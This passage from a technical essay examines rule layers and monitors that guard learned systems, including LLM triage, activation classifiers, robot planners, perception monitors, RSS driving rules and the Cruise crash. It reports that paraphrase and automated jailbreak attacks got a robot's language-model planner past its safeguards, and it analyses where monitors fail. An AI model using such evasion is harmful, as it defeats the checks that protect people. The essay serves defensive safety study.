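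Rules of this kind exclude the worst doses but still permit a wide range, and a dose within that range may be wrong. The blog post compares the method to teaching a self-driving car to avoid certain behaviours, which makes the car safer but not 100% safe.

Even a rule that experts support may do harm that nobody can measure in advance. Jia and colleagues used the patient records to estimate how well each way of choosing doses would work. The network trained to avoid jumps in dose scored higher than the clinicians, but the original network seemed to score higher still. They still prefer the constrained network, because the original one recommended changes that clinicians consider harmful. Neither network has treated anyone, so the records can't show which would save more lives. In the 2021 safety case, Jia and colleagues claim only that the risk "is controlled". They consider it unrealistic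 to assume that the risk can be eliminated when so much depends on the individual patient.

### Outputs whose danger lies in their meaning

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' messages and tell them how urgently they need care. The reply "You can wait until Monday" is sensible for a sore throat but could be fatal for a heart attack. The rule layer therefore has to check the patient's message as well as the reply.

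A simple rule table could look for "chest pain", "can't breathe" and "overdose" in the patient's message. If it finds one of these phrases, it blocks the model's reply and hands the chat to a nurse. This catches "I have chest pain" but misses "it feels as if someone is sitting on my chest" and "my jaw aches and I'm sweating". It also hands over "My father had chest pain last year, but I only need hay fever tablets", which is a false intervention.

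Adding phrases helps only slowly, because possible wordings multiply as contexts do. A five-word sentence with four possible versions of each word has 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. Searching for the single word "chest" would catch more emergencies but would also send every patient who mentions a chest cold to the nurse. The hazard is easy to state in English: the patient describes symptoms of a heart attack and the reply tells them to wait. But a program can't test for that condition by comparing strings. It needs a model that interprets language, so the rule is still explicit but the test of its condition depends on learned weights.

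Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, accept this dependence and write rules about what happens inside the language model. They argue that people can get past text filters by paraphrasing or disguising a request, so GAVEL uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. A classifier detects "cognitive elements" in these activations, such as making a threat or telling someone to click on a link. To train the classifier, the designers collect example sentences for each element, ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element, and record the activations.

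The rules combine elements with "and", "or" and "not". One rule against phishing triggers a refusal if the model is creating content and the content tells someone to click on something, grant access or give personal information. "Click here" and "tap the link below" may produce the same element, which would solve part of the paraphrase problem. As written, though, the rule also fits a dentist's email that asks patients to click to confirm an appointment.

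Rozenfeld and colleagues report that combining elements lowers the share of alarms that are false. With the best of the inputs compared, the classifier detected an average of 95.5% of the elements present, against 82.3% with an alternative. It also coped with combinations that were not in its training examples. In 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, several elements were active at the same point in the text. The evaluation covers only detection and relies on existing methods for the response, such as stopping the model or replacing its answer, so it doesn't measure what share of harmful outputs a complete system would stop.

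### Rules that a language model derives for a robot

When a language model plans a robot's movements, the same object can be harmless or dangerous depending on the plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called RoboGuard. Its designers write general rules in plain language, such as not to harm anyone. A language model that never sees the user's request then uses a map of the robot's surroundings to translate these rules into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "never go to region 3". A conventional program checks the robot's plan against these statements and, if the plan violates them, replaces it with one that satisfies them.

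Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and searching for a weapon. They worded each in ten ways and tried the resulting 70 prompts in three types of simulated environment. When asked directly for the harmful behaviour, the unguarded planner complied in only 1.3% of cases. When an automated attack rewrote the requests to get past the model's safeguards, the planner complied in 92.3%. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% if the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, although ten are too few to rule out occasional false interventions.

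Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the derived rules, whatever the robot's planner proposes. This proves the table claim. The remaining failures occurred because the language model had not derived the right rule, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In simulated office buildings, harmful plans got through in 4.3% of cases when the model reasoned step by step, compared with 12.8% when it wrote the rules directly.

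### Rules written as ordinary code

Rules can depend less on learned models when the hazards are concrete. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for supervising agents, which are programs that let a language model choose a series of actions. Each rule has a trigger, one or more checks, and a response. For example, a rule for a robot arm might trigger when the arm is about to pour, check whether the target is missing from a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and stop the arm if it is. Other possible responses are to ask the user for permission, carry out a preset action, or send the decision back to the language model to reconsider.

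The list of permitted targets gives some protection against hazards that nobody thought of. A laptop or a fuse box is safe because it isn't on the list, even if no engineer ever considered it. The list also causes a false intervention whenever the robot should water a plant that the list leaves out. As described, the check looks only at the target, so it would allow the robot to pour bleach on a houseplant.

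Wang and colleagues tested rules that they had written by hand:

| Test | Risky actions | Cost to harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 750 risky requests to a coding agent, 25 rules | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 harmless |
| 250 hazardous tasks for a robot, 12 rules | Completion fell to 0% in all ten categories, from as much as 79% | Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
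| 8 driving scenarios, 6 rules | The car obeyed traffic law in every run | None given |

Wang and colleagues say that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, but the rules flagged only 333 of 422, or 79%. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent ran 58 programs that did not contain the requested fault. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. All 750 requests were risky, so this test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. For the robot, the rules stopped about one in fourteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

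The robot's 0% result is good evidence that rules can express these hazards. We can infer little from it about hazards outside the test, because Wang and colleagues based the rules on the dataset's descriptions of the risks. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also showed a language model, OpenAI's o1, a tenth of the coding and robot cases and had it write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, though it had seen no driving examples. For the robot, they report 95.6% as both the share of risky tasks caught and the precision, but give the recall as 71%. Recall normally means the share caught, so the true share is unclear.

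The rules missed some hazards and blocked some safe actions. A rule about deleting configuration files covered only the files named in its examples, and another failed to identify a kettle of wine as unsafe to heat. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering plants.

All three systems have explicit rules, but they rely on learned models to different degrees. GAVEL needs a trained classifier to decide whether any of its conditions hold. RoboGuard needs a language model to derive the conditions, but enforces them with conventional software. AgentSpec's hand-written checks are ordinary code, although a robot still has to recognise the objects they refer to. If a rule sends a decision back to the language model, the check also becomes less independent of that model.

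### Completeness relative to a list

A defender of the rule layer can reply that no safety measure covers every conceivable hazard, so a table only has to be complete for a stated list of hazards and a stated operating domain. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system may run, such as dry pavements in daylight for a delivery robot. Engineers can then check that every hazard on the list has a rule and every context has an entry. Jia and colleagues do something similar when they compare their diagrams of safeguards with their hazard table, which lists 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change.

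If such a check succeeds and the other premises hold, no output that creates a listed hazard reaches the machine while it stays in its domain. This result is useful because assessors can examine and challenge the list. But comparing the rule table with the list can't reveal hazards missing from the list. A narrower domain leaves fewer hazards to overlook, but the machine must then detect when rain or dusk takes it outside the domain, which requires more rules.

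Engineers can also extend the table when they discover a new hazard, sometimes before it injures anyone. Jia and colleagues, for example, found the sudden dose changes by testing a published method on old records. Engineers need to check each new rule for conflicts with the existing ones, as Katz recommends.

A long period without incidents is only limited evidence that the table is complete. If a system runs for a million hours and no unlisted hazard causes harm, the formula for failure-free tests in the first section gives 95% confidence that such harm occurs less than about three times per million hours. That upper limit is 3,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical systems.

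Extending the rule table after an incident works only if the incident reveals a condition that a rule can test. After a collision in a flooded underpass, engineers can add water depth to the car's table and fit a sensor to measure it. When a sepsis patient dies after a series of doses that the rules permitted, the hospital often cannot tell which dose a rule should have blocked, or whether any different dose would have saved the patient.

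## Rules that rely on faulty or learned sensing

Premise 3 of the argument for elimination is that the rule layer receives the true state. In practice it receives a measurement, which may be wrong. In the earlier tank example, a sensor that read 8 litres low let the tank overflow even though the layer enforced its table perfectly.

### How large the margin has to be

Let z be the true level, x the reading and e = z − x the amount by which the sensor reads low. The rule permits an inflow u only if x + u ≤ 95. One second later the true level is z + u = x + u + e, which is at most 95 + e. The tank therefore doesn't overflow as long as e is no more than 5 litres, which is the safety margin. In general, if the hazard begins at H and the rule's threshold is T, the margin is large enough when

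H − T ≥ ε,

where ε is the largest error the sensor can make in the dangerous direction. Errors in the other direction only cause false interventions. A sensor that reads 8 litres high would stop the filling at 87 litres.

Old readings need extra margin. If a reading is τ seconds old and the level can rise by r litres a second, the margin has to be at least ε + rτ. At the full inflow of 10 litres a second, a half-second delay uses up the tank's whole 5-litre margin even if the sensor is perfect.

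Many rules combine several measurements, and the formula can amplify an error in one of them. For a car approaching an obstacle at distance d, the spare distance from the formation-flight example becomes d − v²/(2a), with speed v and deceleration a. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the speed reading is 29, the rule calculates 84.1 metres, so an error of 1 metre per second makes the calculated stopping distance almost 6 metres too short. If the distance reading can also be 2 metres too long, the rule needs a margin of about 8 metres.

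Dean and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general method in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. A control barrier function is a quantity like this spare distance, and a safety filter limits how fast it may shrink, as in the formation flight. Dean and colleagues make the filter stricter by an amount that grows with the possible measurement error. This amount also grows with the size of the command, because a wrong estimate of the state leads to a wrong prediction of the command's effect. The guarantee holds only if the designers know a bound on the error, as Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF*.

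A wide margin also leaves capacity unused. To tolerate a sensor that reads up to 20 litres low, the engineers would have to stop filling the 100-litre tank at 80 litres.

### Errors without a known bound

A neural network that estimates distance from a camera image has no known maximum error, whereas the maker of a level sensor can usually state one. Tests of the network reveal only the largest error so far. Suppose engineers test it on 9,999 images and set the rule's error margin to the largest error they find. If the next image comes from the same conditions, the chance that its error exceeds the margin is about 1 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that averages about one excess every 17 minutes. Most of these excesses may be small, but the test does not establish a limit on their size. The 1 in 10,000 estimate also does not apply to conditions the test did not cover, such as fog or night.

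Missing a pedestrian is a different kind of error from measuring a distance inaccurately. A perception network for driving typically outputs a list of objects with their positions, and a rule may use the distance to the nearest one. If the network misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the nearest object on the list may be a van 80 metres away, which makes the distance wrong by 60 metres. If the road beyond the pedestrian is empty, the rule has no distance to check. A safety margin wide enough to cover such cases would keep the car from moving.

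Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured how much safety depends on premise 3. In their simulations, a car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on various roads and in different weather. With perfect sensing, it did so in all 54 scenarios. When neural networks estimated the distance and lane position from images, it did so in only 9. The controller was the same in both cases, so the 45 failures came from perception.

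Miao and colleagues then corrected the estimates during operation. They trained another neural network on test data to learn which true states could produce a given output of the perception networks. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the perception networks output "40 metres" at true distances between 25 and 45 metres, the car brakes as though the distance were 25. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the learned range did not always include the true state. Because a neural network learned the range, it is not a firm bound either.

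Yun and Azizan widen the margin when an image is unfamiliar. In one version, several networks (five, for instance) with different random starting weights estimate the state from the same image. Strong disagreement suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The designers find the largest ratio of error to disagreement on a set of images with known answers, then multiply that ratio by the disagreement on each new image to get the margin. If the ratio is 2 metres per unit, a disagreement of 0.5 gives a margin of 1 metre and a disagreement of 3 gives 6 metres. In simulation, the method kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in conditions that differed from the training data.

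The margin is too small when all the networks agree on a wrong answer. Yun and Azizan's calibration removes some of these cases as outliers, such as images with almost no disagreement but a considerable error. They do so because a few such images would make the ratio so large that the filter would hardly let the machine move. But these confident mistakes are also the kind a rule layer most needs to withstand.

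### When the network and the rules share their perception

In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) observe that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that its estimate of the state is correct. In the example of the missed pedestrian, the controller outputs no braking because its object list shows a clear road. If the rule layer uses the same list, it calculates ample spare distance and lets the output through. Giving the layer its own computer and specification, as a safety bag should have, doesn't help, because the error is already in the data that the controller and the layer both receive. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault causes both the network and the layer meant to check it to fail.

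The obvious remedy is to give the rule layer its own sensor, which is why the collision-avoidance function that Winther and Fredriksen propose can use radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The car brakes when radar picks up an echo from 20 metres ahead, whether or not the camera's network has detected a pedestrian.

Simple sensors provide less information, though. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but can't distinguish between them, so a rule that uses only the laser has to stop the car for both. Engineers can instead use the extra sensor to check the network. The survey cites one system that compares a network's division of an image into road, cars and other regions with lidar measurements, and another that uses a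 second camera to find objects the first one missed. Such comparisons can check shape and position but are little help with meaning, since lidar can confirm that a traffic light is there but not that it is red.

For a quantity as simple as the level in a tank, engineers can install more sensors. With two sensors, the rule can use the higher reading. The tank then overflows only if both read more than 5 litres low, but the rule intervenes unnecessarily whenever either reads too high. With three, the rule can use the middle reading, which is accurate enough as long as two of the three are. Neither arrangement helps if foam on the liquid disturbs all the sensors in the same way.

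### A camera that guides an aircraft

Some perception errors do no harm. An aircraft that steers by camera may misjudge its position from one image and correct its course after the next. Engineers therefore can't work out how often the aircraft will leave the taxiway from the share of images it misjudges alone. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) calculated how often an aircraft would leave the taxiway under an experimental system built around TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line.

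The camera, the network and the surroundings were too complex to analyse directly, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced them with a table of error frequencies. For each true position and heading, the table gives the share of test images on which the network produced each possible answer. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, the table forms a probabilistic model from which software can calculate how likely the modelled aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

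As a simpler example, suppose the network misjudges the position on 10% of images, and three wrong answers in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability that any three images in a row are all wrong is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A table of frequencies assumes this independence once the true state is given. But if the errors come from a long shadow across the taxiway, the network may misjudge all three images together, and the probability could be close to 1 in 10.

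Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks each image during operation. They used a tool named Prophecy to extract rules from the values that the network computes in its later layers. Each rule has a condition on these values and a conclusion about the output, and it describes inputs on which the network tends to be wrong. The guard rejects any image that matches such a rule. It made the modelled system safer with the same controller and aircraft dynamics. The researchers plot the probabilities of leaving the taxiway with and without the guard but do not state the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other results.

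These rules come from the network itself, whereas the rules in a context table come from a hazard analysis. An engineer can read a rule such as "if value 12 is above 0.4 and value 31 is zero, reject the image", but can't judge whether it makes sense. The guard also depends on the same camera as the network.

Since the error frequencies came from a limited set of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for them and for the resulting probabilities. The intervals allow for chance in the choice of images but not for changes in lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but on only 53.87% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore analyses bright and dark conditions separately. On bright images, the network correctly identified two states that differ in both position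 and heading 708 times and confused them with each other 41 times. On dark images, it identified them correctly 598 times and confused them 768 times.

Ferreira and colleagues report a more favourable result from another study of aircraft taxiing, which combined four monitors. The monitors used data from several sensors, conventional image processing and a test for unusual images. On the study's own test data, they prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

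### How many errors perception monitors catch

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors for perception networks by what they examine: the image, the network's internal values, its output, or data from other sensors. The simplest monitors use the confidence score that many networks give with each answer, but a network can give a wrong answer a high score. The survey finds no clear winner among the alternatives, because researchers test them in different ways and get conflicting results. In an earlier comparison by Ferreira and others, several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

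Many monitors reject images that differ from the training data, but Ferreira and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for detecting errors, because a network may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply in flight, were within the system's specified operating range. The second rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared values from the network's final layers with those recorded when its detections were correct.

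The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the network made an error on 20.2% of them. The percentages below follow from the results that Dario and colleagues report:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
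| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the images. They caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected images the network had handled correctly, amounting to about 31% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images they accepted. Used alone, only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

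The test was strict in counting a detection as wrong unless the predicted and true runway outlines overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. Many of these errors might not endanger a landing. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and better ones may exist. But they conclude that monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

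In a further test, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, glare and noise to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of these errors. The noise had distorted the values that the monitor relied on, so the monitor failed along with the network. The monitor for unusual images rejected all of these noisy images, including those the network got right. But with a moderate frosted blur, the two monitors together caught only 29% of errors.

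### Checking whether readings are plausible

Plausibility checks test sensor readings against knowledge of how the world behaves. For example, a program can compare changes in the tank's reading with the inflow. If the sensor always reads 8 litres low, the program can't detect the fault while the tank is filling, because the reading still changes by the right amount each second. Once the tank is full, the reading stays at 92 litres even if 3 litres still flow in every second. The program can then detect the fault, but the spill has already begun.

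A similar check for images is that objects do not suddenly vanish. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that tracks objects over time. The perception network failed to meet the safety requirement in 31 of 100 runs, each time without any internal sign of a problem. In one failure, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output while still in the monitored area. The monitor gave a warning in over 93% of the failures and gave no false alarms in normal operation.

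This is far better than the result for runway images, but the two tests measured different things. When a failure lasts for part of a run, the monitor has many images in which to detect it, and one warning counts as a success. The sample also included only 31 failures, so the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%.

Such checks can miss an object that is tracked normally but mislabelled. In both failures that the monitor missed, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a "statue", with high confidence. The network kept detecting the object, so its track looked normal. If a rule requires the car to give way to pedestrians but not to statues, a layer that applies the rule correctly would still not make the car give way to a pedestrian labelled as a statue. A more cautious rule could require the car to slow down for anything the size of a person, but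 the car would then brake for real statues too.

### Staying within validated conditions

Engineers can also narrow the operating domain to the conditions in which they have tested the sensing. For example, an operator might allow TaxiNet to steer only in daylight and enforce this with a simple light sensor.

Other conditions are harder to detect. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight without fog or rain for their runway detector. The image data contained no information on weather or lighting, so the first monitor in the table checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. A real aircraft could obtain weather reports, but a patch of fog may be too small to appear in one.

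The conditions also have to affect the network's accuracy. Position and attitude made little difference in the runway test, where the error rate was 19.6% inside the specified range and 20.2% over all the images. Ferreira and colleagues say that monitoring the inputs is effective when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors within them. The landing range was clearly defined, with limits such as an approach angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, but the network was still wrong on about one in five images within it.

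## When no safe action is available in time

When a rule layer rejects an output, another command must replace it. Premise 4 of the argument for elimination is that a safe command always exists and that the layer can impose it in time. Whether this is true depends largely on the machine and its surroundings, so even a complete table and perfect sensors can't guarantee it.

### A train, an aircraft and a patient

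A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, as long as the signals keep other trains away, so railway engineers can make braking the response to most of their rules. One exception is a burning train in a tunnel, where the passengers may be safer if the train keeps going until it reaches the open air. Stopping also takes distance, which is 1,000 metres for a train that travels at 40 m/s and brakes at 0.8 m/s². If a rule detects a blocked track only 600 metres ahead, the layer correctly commands braking, but the train still hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s.

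An aircraft in flight can't stop, and its nearest safe state, on a runway, may be an hour away. A rule layer that rejects the network's command has to supply a replacement that keeps the aircraft flying, and keep doing so each cycle until it lands. A train's rule layer only has to apply the brakes, but an aircraft's needs a fallback controller that can fly, such as the conventional control laws on NASA's F-15.

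Withholding a drug that a patient needs can be as dangerous as giving too much. A layer that stops a norepinephrine infusion whenever the dose looks suspicious could cause dangerously low blood pressure. Continuing the previous dose is a better default, but that dose also becomes wrong as the patient's condition changes. The layer can only give a doctor or nurse time to respond, and premise 4 then holds only if one of them arrives before the default starts to do harm.

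### States from which the hazard is still avoidable

Even when a safe action exists, the layer has to start it early enough. The valve in the earlier tank example could close within one cycle. Suppose instead that it takes two seconds to close from fully open, with the inflow falling evenly from 10 litres a second to zero. The inflow then averages 5 litres a second, so 10 more litres enter the tank after the command. To prevent an overflow, the layer must start closing the valve by the time the 100-litre tank holds 90 litres, or 85 litres with the 5-litre margin.

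The original rule fails with this valve. At 85 litres it permits another second of full inflow, because that raises the level only to 95. At 95 litres it permits no inflow, but the valve takes two seconds to close, and by then 105 litres have gone into the tank. No command given at 95 litres can prevent the overflow, even though the tank is not yet overfull.

Control engineers use a *controlled invariant set* to describe the states in which a hazard can still be prevented. From every state in the set, some available output keeps the system inside it. If the set contains no hazardous state, a layer that always selects such an output avoids the hazard indefinitely. Outside the largest such set, the layer can no longer be sure of preventing the hazard, even though it may not have begun. The layer therefore has to act before the system leaves the set.

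For the tank, the state consists of the level v and the current inflow u. The valve can reduce the inflow by 5 litres a second every second, so closing it takes u/5 seconds and lets in another u²/10 litres. With the margin, the set contains every state for which

v + u²/10 ≤ 95.

While the valve closes, the level rises as fast as u²/10 falls, so their sum stays constant and the tank stays in the set. The boundary is at 85 litres at full inflow and at 93.4 litres when the inflow is 4 litres a second. The spare distance in the formation-flight example has the same form, where v²/(2a) is the distance the aircraft needs to stop closing the gap.

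A layer that checks only once a second has to act even earlier. If the level is 84 litres at one check and the valve is fully open, the level will be 94 at the next, which is too late. The layer must test whether the system will still be in the set at the next check, so it has to close a fully open valve once the level passes 75 litres.

Some systems have no such set. For example, the tank under the leaking pipe has none if the layer controls only the inlet valve. Where a set exists, it must allow for the worst-case behavior of the surroundings, which is harder to bound when they include other drivers.

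### A proven following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define such a set for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its actions, so it can supervise a neural network.

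Its simplest rule concerns one car following another. The follower must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. Let v_r be the follower's speed and v_f the lead car's speed. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate by up to a during that time. It then brakes by at least b, while the lead car brakes by at most B. The minimum safe distance is

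d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time before braking at 4 m/s². The follower covers up to 10.25 metres before braking and up to 55.1 metres while braking. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres. If it can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to about 45.4 metres.

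As long as the distance is safe, the network can drive the follower without restriction. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car must carry out a "proper response". It may not accelerate by more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead from behind. In the worst case, the two cars are closest when both have stopped, and the formula still leaves a gap between them. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. The states the car passes through therefore form a controlled invariant set, provided that the lead car stays within the assumed limit and does not reverse.

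Rules for several cars do not conflict in this scheme, because each rule sets an upper limit on acceleration and the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on the choice of rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS also fits the Simplex architecture. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the simpler controller carries out the proper response when the distance becomes unsafe, and the advanced one resumes once the distance exceeds the safe minimum by some margin. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following RSS do not collide longitudinally, meaning along the lane. Checking each step of a proof with software makes an algebra error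 much less likely, but it can't show that real cars and roads satisfy the assumptions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not claim that it can avoid every accident. A car surrounded by other cars in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent them from hitting it. To rule out this situation, they write, the car would have to stay in the parking lot. Their claim is weaker than premise 4, because it allows for people being hurt through another driver's fault.

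Another driver can move a car out of the safe set by cutting in, even when the car behind has done nothing wrong. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the new lead car is only 15 metres ahead, where the formula requires 40.4. If the follower holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car keeps going at 20 m/s, the distance becomes safe again after about 1.6 seconds. If the lead car instead brakes hard at the start of that period, the follower may hit it despite responding exactly as RSS requires.

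### Roads that change the calculation

The RSS formula treats braking ability as a known number. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that braking ability depends on the grip between tyres and road, which varies widely and which nobody knows exactly. Intel, which employed Weast and funded the research, was itself testing RSS with Mobileye in a fleet of self-driving cars.

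Grip depends on the road surface, temperature, water and ice. A downhill slope works against the brakes, and turning uses some of the tyres' grip. Hot or wet brakes or worn tyres can make the follower stop more slowly than expected, and the lead car may stop faster than expected if its owner has fitted better brakes. The two cars can also have different grip on the same stretch of road, for example when the lead car's tyres run in a cleared track and the follower's run just beside it on ice.

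In the example above, suppose that ice limits the follower's braking to 1 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 205.8 metres. A follower that kept the 40.4 metres the formula required for a dry road and responded on time would still hit the stopped car at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h.

Designers could use the worst case everywhere, but cars would then have to keep impractical distances. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. These are their results for a lead car that can brake at between 0.7 and 1.0 g:

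| Follower's braking ability | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |

Other drivers are unlikely to tolerate a gap of almost 700 metres on a warm summer day, and even that may not be enough. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the lead car slides down one side, part of the way up the other, and then backwards into the car behind it.

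Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. The 2017 proof assumes that the follower brakes less sharply than the lead car might. If the follower brakes harder, the cars can be closest while both are still moving. For example, suppose the follower travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lead car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of half a second and no acceleration, the formula requires a distance of 6.9 metres. If the cars start 8 metres apart, their stopping distances put the follower about a metre behind the lead car. But the follower gains 9.1 metres before their speeds match, so it hits the lead car before either stops. They add a second formula for such cases.

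The first of two replies to the objection about grip is in the original RSS paper, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the parameters can differ for wet, icy or snowy roads and that regulators should set reasonable values. They accept that the choice is a compromise. A high value of B covers more of what a lead car might do, but at the extreme it means treating every car ahead as stationary, which would require a gap of 65.4 metres in the example and prevent normal traffic.

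The other reply, from Koopman and colleagues themselves, is to divide the operating domain into many small ones, such as dry flat road or a steep hill with ice, each with fixed limits on grip and braking. Within each small domain, the proof holds for the worst case inside those limits. The car selects a domain using information about its surroundings, and can do so in advance. Near freezing, it could switch to the domain for icy roads before it reaches a bridge, even if no sensor has detected ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car could slow to a crawl because a child may follow. Developers could start with a car limited to less than 20 km/h in many situations and add faster domains as they validate them.

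This makes the rule usable in ordinary traffic, but the guarantee now depends on selecting the right domain. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that uncertainty is easier to handle in this form. If the car selects "dry" on an icy road, premise 3 fails because the layer does not have the true state. If the surface changes after the car has started to brake, for instance because a truck has spilled its load, even a correct selection may leave the car unable to stop or steer, and then no output is safe.

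### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A response meant to reach a safe state can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines Exponent's partly redacted findings with those of a law firm into one timeline:

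| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's computer commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

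In its summary of the findings, Cruise calls the first contact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that the taxi would not have touched the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The braking command came about half a second later, when the taxi had already covered over 4 of the 6.6 metres. So a safe action existed, but only very briefly. Koopman argues that the taxi could have slowed earlier, since it had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan on paths that pointed to a collision. Its software did not consider that the two might collide.

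The second movement matters more for premise 4. After a collision, the taxi was supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. Cruise says the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore made the taxi pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi's own body also largely hid the pedestrian from the lidar, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, meaning that the parts worked as built but the design could not handle the situation.

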